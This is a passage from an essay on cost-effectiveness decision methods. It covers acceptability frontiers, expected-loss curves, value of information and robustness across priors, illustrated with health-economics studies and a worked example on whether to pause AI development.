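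However, its summary ratio of €23,061 per year of healthy life is a median, and the ratio of the averages is €21,338. The program cost more and improved health in all but one of the 10,000 draws, so at a price equal to the median ratio, it is worthwhile in half of them. At a price of €22,000, the program would be worthwhile on average but too expensive in most draws.

### Reporting practice in health economics

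Bilcke and Beutels wrote their tutorial partly because some analysts still chose the treatment most likely to be cost-effective and rarely used some of the better methods.

For example, *Defining the Value of Future Research to Identify the Preferred Treatment* compares treatments for torn knee cartilage in people with osteoarthritis. It calls physical therapy alone the preferred strategy when a year of healthy life is worth less than $13,000, because it had the greatest net benefit "the highest number of times". The correct choice is the treatment with the greatest average net benefit. Those averages were available, because the study also plots the expected value of perfect information, which can't be calculated without them.

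Software can contain a related error. Before a correction in July 2025, BCEA (2025), an R package for health economists, plotted the acceptability frontier using the probability for the treatment most likely to be cost-effective instead of the one with the best average. In Example A, the old method would give 80 percent, the share of draws favoring carrying on. The correct figure is 20 percent, the share favoring the pause.

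The developers say the change makes very little difference in most cases, but the results may differ when costs or effects are highly skewed. Costs and effects in models of AI catastrophe are likely to be skewed, so an economist who used an earlier version to draw a frontier for a pause should redraw it.

Bilcke and Beutels recommend plotting the expected loss of each option against the price of health. The lowest curve at each price is for the best option, and its height is the value of perfect information. The gap between that curve and another is how much more one expects to lose by choosing the other option. An economist could draw this chart for Example A from the two loss columns in the table that varies the value of a life. Eckermann, Briggs and Willan proposed such curves in 2008, but Bilcke and Beutels found that few analysts use them and that many national guidelines seem to leave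 them out.

An expected-loss chart doesn't show the share of draws favoring each policy, which Wolff and colleagues think decision makers also need. Their heat map shows both. The analyst can plot the shares and color each curve by its expected loss, from blue for a small loss to red for a large one, or plot the expected losses and color each curve by its share. The second version is better for comparing many pause lengths because the curves stay readable. Since the colors no longer identify the policies, the analyst has to label the curves.

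Wolff and colleagues suggest that a planner may prefer an option with a higher share if it adds little to the expected loss. Reporting both figures shows her how much it adds. In Example A, choosing the policy with the 80 percent share would mean giving up 0.335 years of consumption per person. With only two or three policies, a small table works as well as a heat map.

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss assumes that the planner is neutral toward risk and can reverse her decision without loss, as Bilcke and Beutels acknowledge. A reader who rejects risk neutrality can still use the reported losses, for instance to apply the cautious rule that Ades and colleagues propose.

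### What "robust" can mean

Calling a result robust is informative only if researchers say what they varied. *Cost-effectiveness of a community-based dementia support model* reports a 72.2 percent probability that the service is cost-effective if a year of healthy life is worth £20,000, and it reports that its results were stable when the number of replications rose from 5,000 to 10,000. The stability shows only that the study ran enough replications, not that different data or assumptions would give the same figure.

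A large share of draws favoring one policy isn't evidence of robustness either. In the example where carrying on is better in 99 percent of draws, the choice reverses if the probability of Gan's scenario rises from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. In Example A, only 20 percent of draws favor the pause, but the probability of the most dangerous case has to fall by almost half before carrying on becomes better.

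A stronger claim is that the same policy has the highest expected welfare under every prior that the evidence allows. Iskandar calls these priors a credal set and recommends reporting the lowest and highest value of information across the set, so that readers don't mistake the result from a single prior for a test of robustness.

Consider again the two economists with the uniform and log-uniform priors. If the pause costs half a year, the choice is robust to their disagreement, because the pause is better on average under either prior or any mixture of the two. It is not robust if the pause costs 1.08 years:

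| Prior | Best policy | Average D | Share favoring a pause | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Pause | +0.74 | 71% | 0.15 years |
| Log-uniform | Carry on | −0.31 | 26% | 0.26 years |
| 29% uniform, 71% log-uniform | Tie | 0.00 | 39% | 0.45 years |

Perfect information is worth more under the mixture than under either original prior, which Iskandar proves can happen. Across a set of mixtures, the lowest value always occurs at one of the original priors, but the highest may occur at a mixture, so an economist who calculated only the first two rows would understate how much the research could be worth. Here the highest value occurs at the tie, where the planner is least sure which policy to choose.

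A choice that remains best under every prior in the set may still depend on assumptions that all the priors share. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using BCEA* points out that comparing averages would be enough to make every decision if analysts completely trusted their models and data. An economist who calls the pause in Example A robust should therefore add that she assumed the pause removes the same fraction of the danger in every draw, and that she left out rival countries.
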